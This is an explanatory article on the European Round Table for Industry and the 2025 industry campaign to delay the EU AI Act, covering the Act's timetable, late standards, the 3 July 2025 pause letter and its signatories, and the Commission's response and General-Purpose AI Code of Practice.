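# The European Round Table for Industry and the 2025 campaign to pause the EU AI Act

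## The AI Act's timetable and the ERT's position before summer 2025

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, banning a few practices, placing heavy requirements on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and leaving most other systems with light duties or none. Its obligations begin in stages, and in the summer of 2025 European companies and trade associations asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to postpone stages that had not yet begun. The best-known request was an open letter of 3 July 2025 from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst.

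The European Round Table for Industry (ERT), a forum of about 60 chief executives and chairs of large European companies, did not organise that letter. The ERT and the letter's signatories are easy to confuse because some companies are represented in both groups. A statement by the ERT differs from a letter that a member signs in his or her own name, and both differ from the position of a member's company.

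### The original timetable

Under Article 113, the AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 113*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

| Date | What begins to apply | Months after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices, definitions, staff training in AI | 6 |
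| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; EU and national supervisory bodies | 12 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III | 24 |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in regulated products | 36 |

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Article 113 delays one provision on these models, the Commission's power to fine their providers, until August 2026. Annex III lists high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples of high-risk uses, and robot-assisted surgery as an example involving regulated products.

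August 2026 was the most important date for most companies. The law firm DLA Piper pointed out in *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025) that the prohibitions barely affect ordinary business, while the high-risk category includes recruitment and credit checks.

### Why companies were waiting

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. A provider must manage risks, use data of adequate quality and allow for human oversight, but the Act gives little detail on how much of each is enough. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of the Act's technical standards, says the legislator deliberately left this detail to standards drafted by industry experts, as EU product safety law has long done.

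A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into a technical specification. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee, JTC 21, at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has checked a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject explains that the burden of proof then moves to the authorities, who must show that the product breaks the law.

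The standards are voluntary, as Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet (2025) in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, but he added that they would make compliance "much easier". A company that went ahead without them would have to guess what they would require, and might have to redo its documentation and testing when they appeared.

By spring 2025 the standards were badly late. The Commission had requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on JTC 21's work, gives the first deadline as April 2025, though Kroet and DLA Piper both give August 2025. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to start, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards even if the committee met it. The presentation projected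 the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and the Commission would then have to check them.

Drafts of the standards would be available sooner. Slides from May 2025 by Hallensleben (2025), who chaired JTC 21, put the public consultation on most drafts in the second half of 2025 and "mature content" in early 2026. A large company with people on the committee could work from those drafts more easily than a small firm could. Hallensleben attributed the delay to the novelty of the subject, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never written a standard.

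Providers of GPAI models were waiting for a different document, the Code of Practice, a voluntary text they can use to show that they meet their duties. The Act required it by 2 May 2025, but the European Parliament's research service recorded that the code missed that deadline (EPRS, 2025). Early that month, the Commission's AI Office told those helping to draft the code to expect the final version "ahead of August 2025", according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). The duties began on 2 August. DLA Piper noted that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices were also late, coming out two days after the prohibitions took effect, and that guidance on high-risk systems was behind schedule.

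So the complaint about timing had a solid basis, and the EU's legislators later accepted much of it. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, says that late standards and late national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Late standards are an argument for postponing the high-risk rules, but they add little to the case against the GPAI duties, which relied on the Code.

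### "Stop the clock"

The phrase came from a different area of EU law. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen large companies' duties to report on their environmental and social impact and to check their supply chains for harm to people and the environment (due diligence). Changes to the content of these duties were bound to take long to negotiate, so the Commission put the changes to the dates in a separate proposal. Parliament and Council adopted that proposal as Directive (EU) 2025/794 on 14 April, less than seven weeks later. It gave two more years to companies that had not yet started reporting, and delayed the first due diligence duties by one year.

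A stop-the-clock law therefore keeps an adopted obligation in law but postpones the date it starts to apply. This was understandably attractive to companies facing the AI Act, because the EU had delayed the sustainability directive this way in weeks. That delay also gave lawmakers time to work on a companion proposal to cut the duties themselves. People who wanted to preserve the substance of the AI Act thus had reason to be wary of a similar delay, even if it looked purely technical.

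### What kind of body the ERT is

The ERT dates from 1983. Its membership leaflet describes membership as "personal, not corporate, and by invitation only" (ERT, 2025). According to the leaflet, updated on 28 May 2025, the ERT had 60 members, whose companies had combined revenues of €2 trillion and employed 5 million people. Jean-François van Boxmeer, chairman of Vodafone, chaired the ERT. Its members include heads of British, Swiss and Norwegian companies as well as EU ones.

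ERT members join as individuals, but in practice a seat can look much like the company's. When Pekka Lundmark left the ERT in May 2025, his successor as head of Nokia, Justin Hotard, joined at the same meeting. The formal rule still matters for interpreting signatures on a petition, since a company can support one without its chief executive having put anything to the ERT.

Committees of members oversee the ERT's work in each policy field, and working groups of staff from their companies do much of the drafting. A secretariat of ten in Brussels supports them. The forum stands out for the rank of its members and of the people who meet them. In November 2023, its members met the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in Stuttgart (ERT, 2023).

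BusinessEurope, the best-known business lobby in Brussels, speaks for firms of all sizes through its members, which are national federations such as France's MEDEF. As it is a recognised employers' organisation, the Commission must consult it before proposing laws on social policy. The ERT has no such right to be consulted and speaks only for its 60 members.

### What the ERT asked for

The ERT set out its view of the draft Act in March 2023, during negotiations on the law, in an "expert paper" by its working group on digital transformation. ERT's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) welcomed regulating AI by risk but asked for considerably less regulation than the draft contained.

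It wanted a narrower definition of AI. The draft's list of techniques included statistical methods and search and optimisation, which the paper called "quite simple" and present in nearly all digital technology; the law should cover only software that can learn. (A page later, arguing about general-purpose AI, the same paper wants a definition "broad enough to encompass all variants". The two requests are hard to square.)

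The paper proposed that a listed use should count as high-risk only if a malfunction would directly harm people and no human took the final decision. It argued, for example, that not every automatic CV filter should be high-risk. The final Act moved partway towards this position. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. This is weak evidence of the ERT's influence, since the member states' governments had already proposed a similar filter, as the paper notes.

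The ERT asked the legislators to delete every reference to general-purpose AI from the Act, arguing that all AI is general until someone applies it to a purpose. It said the law should neither burden nor exempt the providers of general-purpose models. The legislators did not agree, and the final Act has a separate chapter on these models.

The paper's only request about timing was that the Commission specify, within a year of the Act's entry into force, when a system's output counts as decisive. It did not ask for a longer transition.

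The ERT's position is easily confused with that of an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, which more than 150 executives, investors and researchers published on 30 June 2023. They said that the draft Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*, named the heads of Renault and Siemens and the chief AI scientist of Meta among the signatories. They objected to Parliament's version of the text, which regulated foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) regardless of their use. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the rest to an expert regulator, but did not ask for more time.

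The letter conceded that some rules were necessary, but more weakly in German than in English. The English version lists safety testing before the release of new models among the "requirements that must be enforced". The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), calls it one of several essential aspects that must of course be examined.

Five of the signatories appear in the ERT's membership list of May 2025:

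- Leonhard Birnbaum of E.ON
- Aiman Ezzat of Capgemini
- Christel Heydemann of Orange
- Timotheus Höttges of Deutsche Telekom
- Jim Hagemann Snabe of Siemens

The 2025 list does not prove that all five were members in 2023, but at least Birnbaum was already on the list that the ERT (2021) issued in October 2021. All five signed under their company titles, and the letter does not mention the ERT. Other signatories came from companies whose ERT member in 2025 was someone else. René Obermann, for example, signed as chairman of Airbus, whose ERT member was its chief executive, Guillaume Faury. The letter is a poor guide to the ERT's views because these five were among more than 150 signatories.

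The ERT's own letter followed three weeks later, on 20 July, and was friendlier. Van Boxmeer and Christian Klein, the head of SAP, wrote to Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, that "Europe needs rules to govern this new technology". *Views of the European Round Table for Industry on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) no longer asked for general-purpose AI to be removed from the text, only for care with "overly demanding requirements". Unlike the March paper and the open letter, it also asked for a transition of "at least 36 months", so that the standards could be written and companies could build them into products.

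The ERT was already making the 2025 campaign's argument in 2023, and it got part of what it wanted. The Act allowed 36 months for AI in regulated products, which matters a great deal to makers of machinery and medical equipment, but only 24 for the uses in Annex III.

The ERT did not at first contest the dates once they were law. *The Digital Transformation of Industry*, which the ERT published in July 2024 with a foreword by Ezzat, again welcomed the risk-based approach but said that European regulation of AI had become excessive and at times contradictory. It asked for a "lenient and practical" reading of the high-risk categories, and for standards and guidelines that left companies enough time to prepare. Its section on AI did not ask for a delay, though a reader in 2025 could see the request for enough time to prepare as a first step towards one.

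### Rome, May 2025

The ERT's members held their spring plenary in Rome on 19 May 2025. Their guest was Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank. The ERT had promoted his report on Europe's competitiveness since its publication in September 2024. The members discussed how governments had received the report and where progress on its recommendations had stalled, notably on financing and competition policy. Italy's defence minister and chief of defence staff also spoke.

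At the meeting, the ERT reorganised its committees to match the new Commission's priorities. ERT's *Europe's corporate leaders gear up to meet Europe's Competitiveness challenge* (2025), the press release of that day, lists eight fields of work, each under two co-chairs. The new "Tech, AI & Data" committee replaced "Digital Transformation", adding AI to the title. Ezzat, who had chaired the old committee, became co-chair of the new one with Roy Jakobs of Philips, according to ERT's *Tech, AI & Data* page. Another new committee, "Single Market Completion & Simplification", took up simplification, which the Commission was already citing as its reason for rewriting its sustainability rules.

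All five ERT members who had signed the 2023 open letter were in Rome, and reports that the Commission might postpone parts of the AI Act were circulating that month. The press release calls for "rapid acceleration" by the Commission and the member states and mentions the Clean Industrial Deal, defence and simplification, but not the AI Act. The members may well have discussed the Act in private, but the ERT was not publicly asking for a pause six weeks before the letter of 3 July.

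## June and July 2025: the calls for a pause and who signed them

Sixteen days after the ERT's members met in Rome, DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for the technology industry, asked the Commission to delay part of the AI Act. By early July the Polish government, another trade association and two groups of executives had also asked for delays. The requests covered different duties and would have delayed them for different lengths of time, though they are all described as calls to "stop the clock".

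### The calls of June

DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), dated 4 June, requested a delay only for the high-risk requirements and named no date. Each requirement would begin to apply 12 months after its harmonised standard came out. The association cited estimates from inside JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, that the first might not be ready before mid-2026 and the full set not before December 2026. On those estimates, the last requirements for Annex III systems would have begun to apply about 16 months late.

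DIGITALEUROPE wanted an exemption for GPAI models instead of a pause. A model already on the market would be exempt from the new duties, apart from those on copyright, unless its provider changed it so much that it counted as a different model. Many of the paper's other proposals would have cut the Act permanently. The association wanted to abolish the register of high-risk systems, drop the separate assessment of their effects on fundamental rights and deny authorities access to source code.

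On 6 June, Poland, which chaired the meetings of EU ministers in the first half of 2025, took up the idea of a delay. The presidency's background note, the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), contains a long list of suggestions from industry and others, including reusing the sustainability "stop-the-clock" for technology laws "if compliance tools like standards are not available". The presidency offered the list "for further analysis", not as a formal proposal. At the meeting, however, the Polish deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, promoted the idea, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*.

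Standerski explained his position five days later to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He opposed an unconditional pause and said a duty should be delayed only if the tool for complying with it was missing. This included the GPAI duties if the Code of Practice was late. He also saw a practical difficulty, because those duties would start on 2 August and the Commission did not expect to propose any amendment before the last quarter of the year. He suggested that the Commission could, as a stopgap, agree informally not to take member states to court for failing to apply the rules.

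The US Chamber of Commerce backed Poland on the day of the meeting. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the Chamber, complained that the heaviest duties fell on developers of general-purpose AI, most of them American. They also said a small firm's initial costs for a high-risk system would be €300,000 to €400,000, and attributed that figure to the EU's impact assessment. A delay would only postpone these costs, unless lawmakers changed the duties in the meantime.

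On 26 June, as the EU's heads of government met in Brussels, CCIA Europe, which represents mainly large American technology companies, asked them to instruct the Commission to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". The request explicitly included the GPAI rules due in August and gave no end date. Unlike DIGITALEUROPE, CCIA Europe did not tie each duty to a particular standard, so it left open who would decide whether the missing elements were complete. Some governments were receptive. Stieffatre, in *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*, named Poland, the Czech Republic and Germany as countries where the idea was gaining ground.

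Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also called for a freeze that month. This prompted Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, to draft a letter and collect nearly 30 signatures from founders and investors within days. Sifted published it on 30 June in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). The signatories included Anton Osika of Lovable, which makes software that writes software, and Steffen Tjerrild of Synthesia, which makes AI video. They wanted a pause until the law was clear, and their main complaint was the unfinished Code, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Julia Elf, Schildt's business partner, argued that large companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff but start-ups could not.

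The founders wanted different things from a pause. Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025) quotes Oscar Höglund and Karl Rosander as supporters of the campaign. Höglund, of the music company Epidemic Sound, said the Code needed more time because it risked weakening copyright protection, and he hoped the pause would lead to stricter rules. Rosander, whose company makes drones, thought the whole Act should be "rethought".

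### The letter of 3 July

General Catalyst had presented the EU AI Champions Initiative at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The initiative had more than 60 member companies then, and its stated aim was to get established European industries to use AI faster. By July it had over 120 members, according to Silicon Canals (2025).

The EU AI Champions Initiative published its letter to von der Leyen and three other commissioners on its website. The signatories ask the Commission to propose a two-year pause covering both GPAI models and high-risk systems. This would have moved the GPAI duties from August 2025 to August 2027, and the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to August 2028. The letter does not mention the high-risk rules for regulated products, due in August 2027, but the initiative told Silicon Canals that it meant these too, which would have moved them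 to August 2029.

The signatories wanted the pause to give companies time to implement the rules, because guidelines and standards were still in preparation, and to give the EU time for "further simplification of the new rules". Later in the letter, they said that simplification should cover GPAI models, high-risk systems and other digital laws. They said they had "detailed proposals" for this but did not set them out.

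The signatories wanted time to wait for the standards, but they were also asking the EU to reopen a law it had adopted a year earlier. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025), stressed that they did not question the need for regulation and wanted legal certainty. His reading fits the letter's tone, and the signatories do accept that AI must be subject to "simplified and practical regulation".

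Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company that signed, said it was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act". In Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025), he objected that a company that substantially modifies an AI system takes on its provider's duties, yet nobody could tell him what counted as a substantial modification. He also feared that 27 countries would interpret the Act in 27 ways. Clear guidance from the Commission could define the term without any change to the dates, but a two-year delay alone would not.

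The request to pause the duties on GPAI models came only 30 days before they were due to apply, and the Commission had not proposed a delay. Even the sustainability delay had taken almost seven weeks, so there was almost no chance of passing a law to stop the GPAI duties before they began. Parliament and the Council could still have suspended them afterwards.

BusinessEurope joined the calls on 17 July with a more limited request. According to MLex's *EU digital rulebook needs to be simplified, trade association says* (2025), it wanted two more years for the high-risk requirements but only a grace period for the Code of Practice.

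| Call | High-risk duties | GPAI duties |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITALEUROPE, 4 June | 12 months after each standard | No pause, but existing models largely exempt |
| Poland, 6 and 11 June | Until standards are ready | Until the Code is ready |
| CCIA Europe, 26 June | Until missing elements are in place | Until missing elements are in place |
| Founders' letter, 30 June | Until the law is clear | Until the law is clear |
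| EU AI Champions Initiative, 3 July | Two years | Two years |
| BusinessEurope, 17 July | Two years | Grace period for the Code |

### Who signed, and who sat in the ERT

Press reports disagree on the number of signatories. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a Financial Times count of 44, Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* gives 49, and Pinsent Masons reported 50. The organiser's page later showed 58 names. The counts most likely differ because people went on signing after the first reports. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of European CEOs call for postponement of EU's AI law* (2025) gives 46 signatories "on Thursday morning", the day the letter came out. The organiser's page includes the 50 employers listed in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* and eight later additions, including the picture services Freepik and Photoroom and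 the aerospace and defence association ASD.

Of the 58 signatories, 52 signed for companies, many of them start-ups. Five signed for trade associations and one, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, signed for the initiative itself.

Four of the 58 appear among the 60 members on the ERT's list of 28 May 2025:

- Guillaume Faury of Airbus
- Roy Jakobs of Philips
- Ola Källenius of Mercedes-Benz
- Patrick Pouyanné of TotalEnergies

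The European Round Table for Industry's August 2025 list, *ERT Members*, still includes all four. They signed for their companies, and the letter does not mention the ERT. Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch chip-making machine manufacturer ASML, also signed, but the company's ERT member was its chair, Nils Andersen. The letter therefore had signatories from five companies with a seat at the ERT, four of whom were ERT members themselves.

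Jakobs is the most interesting of the four because the ERT had made him co-chair of its committee on technology, AI and data six weeks earlier. His signature makes it plausible that the committee discussed a pause, but it is not evidence of what the committee thought. His fellow co-chair, Aiman Ezzat of Capgemini, did not sign, nor did the other four people on the ERT's 2025 list who had signed the open letter of 2023. RCR Wireless noted that the telecoms companies did not sign either. Their absence matters because the heads of Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica had seats in the ERT, and Vodafone's chairman chaired it.

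Searches found no public ERT statement from June or July 2025 on pausing the AI Act, though one may exist. The ERT did take part in some of the discussions that led to the idea. The Polish presidency's note lists it among 13 organisations at a 10 April round table on simplifying digital rules, alongside BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE, but does not record who suggested what. The ERT also co-signed a statement, published by Accountancy Europe, that mentions a "stop-the-clock", but that statement is about sustainability reporting.

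### Siemens and SAP

Christian Bruch signed as chief executive of Siemens Energy, which makes turbines and grid equipment and is a separate company from Siemens. Siemens did not sign, although several reports named it as a signatory, including *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025).

Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, had refused to sign the letter. He told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung later in July, in a joint interview with Christian Klein of SAP, that it did not go far enough. "The AI Act is one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind," he said, according to Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation*. He objected to contradictions and overlaps between the Act and the EU's other rules on data, and wanted lawmakers to revise the rules, which a delay would have left unchanged.

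He was harsher still about the Data Act, an EU law on access to the data that connected products generate, which he called "toxic" for digital business models. Siemens sells machines and software that produce large amounts of this data, so it had a direct commercial interest in the rules. Klein's main argument was that Europe should reform its data rules first and not simply copy American spending on data centres, because a shortage of infrastructure was not what held it back. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* attributes the same order of priorities to both men.

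It is not certain which letter Busch turned down. Business Today says Alphabet and Meta signed it, and Techzine says Google and Meta sent it, but neither company is among the 58 names. Just before this, Techzine mentions the request by 46 chief executives for a two-year pause, so both reports probably mean the letter of 3 July and describe it wrongly.

Klein was a member of the ERT, and two years earlier he had co-signed its letter asking for a transition of at least 36 months. Busch was not a member; Siemens' chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, held the company's seat. Both executives were speaking for their own companies in the interview. Still, Busch's refusal is a reason not to assume that the 56 ERT members who did not sign opposed a pause. Some may have, but others may have wanted larger changes or never seen the letter.

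### The arguments over a pause

The best argument for delay was that companies could not yet know in detail what the high-risk rules required. Even some opponents of a long pause accepted this. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, and Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, argued against suspending the Act, but wrote in *Don't abandon our values* that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative". This was a considerable concession from Hallensleben, whose committee was writing the standards.

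They objected to the length and purpose of the delay. They argued that a long suspension would show that the EU had lost confidence in its own law and would look like giving in to the US government, which had reportedly asked the EU to stop enforcement. It would also prolong the uncertainty for European AI companies. They wanted the EU to give small firms a single package of guidance and to consider having one central agency enforce its digital laws.

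Critics of the 3 July letter had a good point about uncertainty. A company can plan for duties it knows will begin in August 2028, but if lawmakers are also rewriting those duties until then, it does not know what to plan for and may sensibly do nothing. The signatories would presumably answer that simpler rules are worth the wait. That may be right, but simpler rules are a different benefit from legal certainty.

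The May projection for the first standards was the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so an extension of "a few more months" from August 2026 might have run out just as they appeared. Companies would then have had little time to adapt their products. DIGITALEUROPE's proposal of 12 months after the standards' publication dealt with this better than a short delay or a flat two years. The two-year delay would have applied even if the standards had arrived early.

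But DIGITALEUROPE's rule would also have rewarded delay, because industry experts do much of the drafting of standards and each month they lost would have given companies another month without the duty. In June, Standerski warned Bertuzzi that any postponement could let industry put off its work on the standards. DIGITALEUROPE would have increased this danger by also abolishing the Commission's power to write "common specifications", which can stand in for late or inadequate standards. It argued that the possibility of such substitutes discouraged companies from investing in the standards. Without common specifications, however, the start of the law would have depended entirely on the standards bodies.

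Civil society groups went further and blamed industry for the existing delay to the standards. On 9 July, 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the European consumer association BEUC, wrote to the Commission with nine individuals, most of them academics. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) called it "especially regrettable" that companies were citing missing standards when industry was mainly responsible for the delay. The letter does not show that industry was responsible. It cites research by one of its signatories, Corporate Europe Observatory, on companies' influence on the standards, but companies can greatly influence a text without slowing it down. Hallensleben had attributed the delay to the difficulty of the work. As chair he was not neutral either, but his account is at least as plausible.

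The groups made a stronger case when they predicted that a pause would lead to weaker rules. They pointed to the sustainability laws, where the Commission had promised simplification and then proposed to cut companies' duties substantially. The executives' letter partly supported this prediction, since it openly asked for the rules to be simplified during the pause. The groups welcomed efforts to make digital laws clearer and more coherent, but they wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation before any amendment. However, they offered few answers for a company that would have to comply in August 2026 without a standard to follow.

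The case for pausing the GPAI duties was weaker. The Code was late, but the Commission could not fine providers until August 2026, so they already had a year in which it could not fine them for mistakes. Most of the 52 companies behind the letter of 3 July also use general-purpose models without building them (Mistral and Black Forest Labs are exceptions). A pause would have delayed the documentation that the Act obliges providers to supply to companies building on their models. Weber of Mirakl gave one reason a user of models might still want a pause: if American providers withdrew their newest models from Europe because of the Act, the companies relying on them would fall behind competitors elsewhere.

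## July and August 2025: the Commission refuses a pause and publishes the Code of Practice

Before the letter of 3 July, the Commission had already said publicly that it might delay parts of the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the EU's digital ministers on 6 June that "we should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late, according to Report's *EU could postpone flagship AI rules, tech chief says* (2025). At that meeting, Poland promoted a conditional delay. The Czech deputy industry minister wanted two more years for everything not yet in force, while Spain's digital minister preferred "synchronizing our clocks" to stopping them, according to Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

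Virkkunen also told the ministers that talk of a delay had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process. Her own remarks added to that uncertainty. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who argued against a long suspension, told Andrews that the Commission was "heavily divided" and that its officials were telling the press different things.

According to Pinsent Masons, Virkkunen told Politico at the start of July that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, depending on whether the standards were finished. A few days later, a journalist who had read the interview said Virkkunen also wanted companies to have a year to comply once the standards were final, which is close to what DIGITALEUROPE had proposed in June. She apparently expected the standards in August 2025. The committee writing them projected the first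 ones for late 2026, so by that projection her condition for a delay was already met.

### The answer of 4 July

The day after the letter came out, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was asked at the midday press briefing when the Commission would decide on the calls for a delay. He answered that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". According to the transcript, the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he said this was because Parliament and Council had written the deadlines into law and the Commission had to enforce them.

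That explains why the Commission could not suspend the Act by itself, but it could still propose an amendment, as it had for the sustainability rules in February. Regnier did not rule this out. He mentioned the simplification package planned for later in the year, and another spokesperson had said that "all options remain open" for that package, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

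Regnier was least firm on the high-risk rules. He listed August 2026 among the legal deadlines, but when a second journalist asked about Virkkunen's interview, he said he would "of course confirm" her remarks. He added that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready". The journalist asked again whether a decision would come in August, and Regnier again deferred to Virkkunen.

Most news reports covered only the refusal. *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025), published by Reuters, reported that the Commission would keep to the agreed timeline. This was right about the GPAI duties, which were four weeks away, but the Commission had not decided what to do about the high-risk rules.

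The Commission did not decide in August either. On 6 August, Bertuzzi wrote in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* (2025) that a decision would come in September at the earliest, and that the wait had left companies uncertain and given the Act's opponents a chance to lobby for changes. On 22 September, Commission official Yvo Volman told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not under consideration, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). His wording did not rule out a partial delay, and the EU later postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028.

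### What the Code contains

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the date set in the Act. Drafting had begun in September 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including model providers, small companies, academics, rights-holders and civil society groups. IAPP attributed the delay to disputes over the content. One dispute was over copyright, and Kroet noted that technology companies and publishers were both unhappy with the drafts.

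The Code has three chapters. The two on transparency and copyright are for all providers of GPAI models and correspond to their duties under Article 53 of the Act. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form describing its model, keeps the form up to date and passes the relevant parts to authorities and to companies building on the model. Under the copyright chapter, it adopts a policy on its training material. It promises, among other things, to respect machine-readable signals that rights-holders use to keep their websites out of training data, and to give rights-holders a contact for complaints.

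The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter covers risks such as cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Signatories must assess these risks, decide whether they are acceptable, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

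The Code gave providers a method to follow, but some of its commitments are hard to interpret. The eighth requires a provider to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk within the company (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to give the people concerned enough staff, money and computing power. More than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published a report on what this commitment requires, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

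### What a signatory gains

The Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance some other way. Companies that refuse to sign still have the same duties.

The Code offers less protection than a harmonised standard would, because following it brings no presumption of conformity (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

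Regnier had said on 4 July that the Commission was willing to discuss when signatories would start applying the Code and was considering the end of 2025. The Commission settled on a looser arrangement, saying that in the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

### The guidelines on GPAI models

A company needs to know whether it is a provider of a GPAI model before it can use the Code. The Commission's guidelines address that question, but the Commission published them only on 18 July, after the Code came out. Their absence left "some practical gaps", according to William Fry's *EU publishes final draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

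As a rule of thumb, the guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. They treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data, takes far less.

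This partly answered Hugo Weber of Mirakl, who had complained that nobody could tell him what counted as a substantial modification. But he was talking about AI systems, and the threshold applies only to models. Companies that changed a high-risk system built on a model still had no comparable threshold.

### How far this met the letter's complaint

The signatories of the 3 July letter had objected that the documents they needed for compliance were not ready. The Commission published both main documents for GPAI models within 15 days of the letter. It would probably have done so anyway, since Virkkunen had already promised to publish the Code before August.

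Providers' duties began 23 days after the Commission published the Code and 15 days after it published the guidelines. The Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board did not confirm that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance until 1 August, the day before the duties began. A company reading the Code for the first time in July could hardly have put it into practice in time. The large providers were better placed because they had taken part in the drafting and seen several earlier versions.

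The Code did not help companies waiting for the high-risk standards, which most of the companies behind the letter were more likely to need than the Code.

### Who signed and who refused

The signatories include most of the leading American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI) and European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

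Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the Code, though they had also signed the letter asking for a two-year pause. The two decisions are consistent, because once the Commission had refused to pause the GPAI duties, both companies had to comply with them, and the Code was the officially approved way to do it. Their decision to sign the Code does suggest that they found the finished text workable, which weakens the case that GPAI providers needed two more years.

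Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. It regarded the copyright provisions as overreach and other requirements as harmful to innovation. Google signed the full Code but warned that it and the Act could slow AI development in Europe.

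CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, had complained in June that the Code had not been published. When the Code appeared, the association said it still placed a disproportionate burden on providers and left signatories worse off than companies that did not sign. The Commission claims that signatories are better off, and both could be right about different companies. A signatory takes on detailed commitments that a non-signatory can try to avoid by reading the Act more narrowly, but the non-signatory then runs a greater risk that the AI Office will disagree.

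European Commission records from April 2026 show 28 full signatories to the code, but by September the number had fallen to 21. Eight little-known organisations, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had left the list, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. All the large developers that had signed remained, xAI was still a partial signatory, and Meta was still absent.

### The ERT companies' stake in the Code

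Executives from five companies with an ERT seat signed the July letter. None of those companies has signed the Code, and neither have SAP or Siemens. The Code is for companies that provide GPAI models, and most ERT companies use or adapt models made by others, so the missing signatures are not a boycott. Under the one-third threshold, these companies can usually fine-tune a model without becoming its provider.

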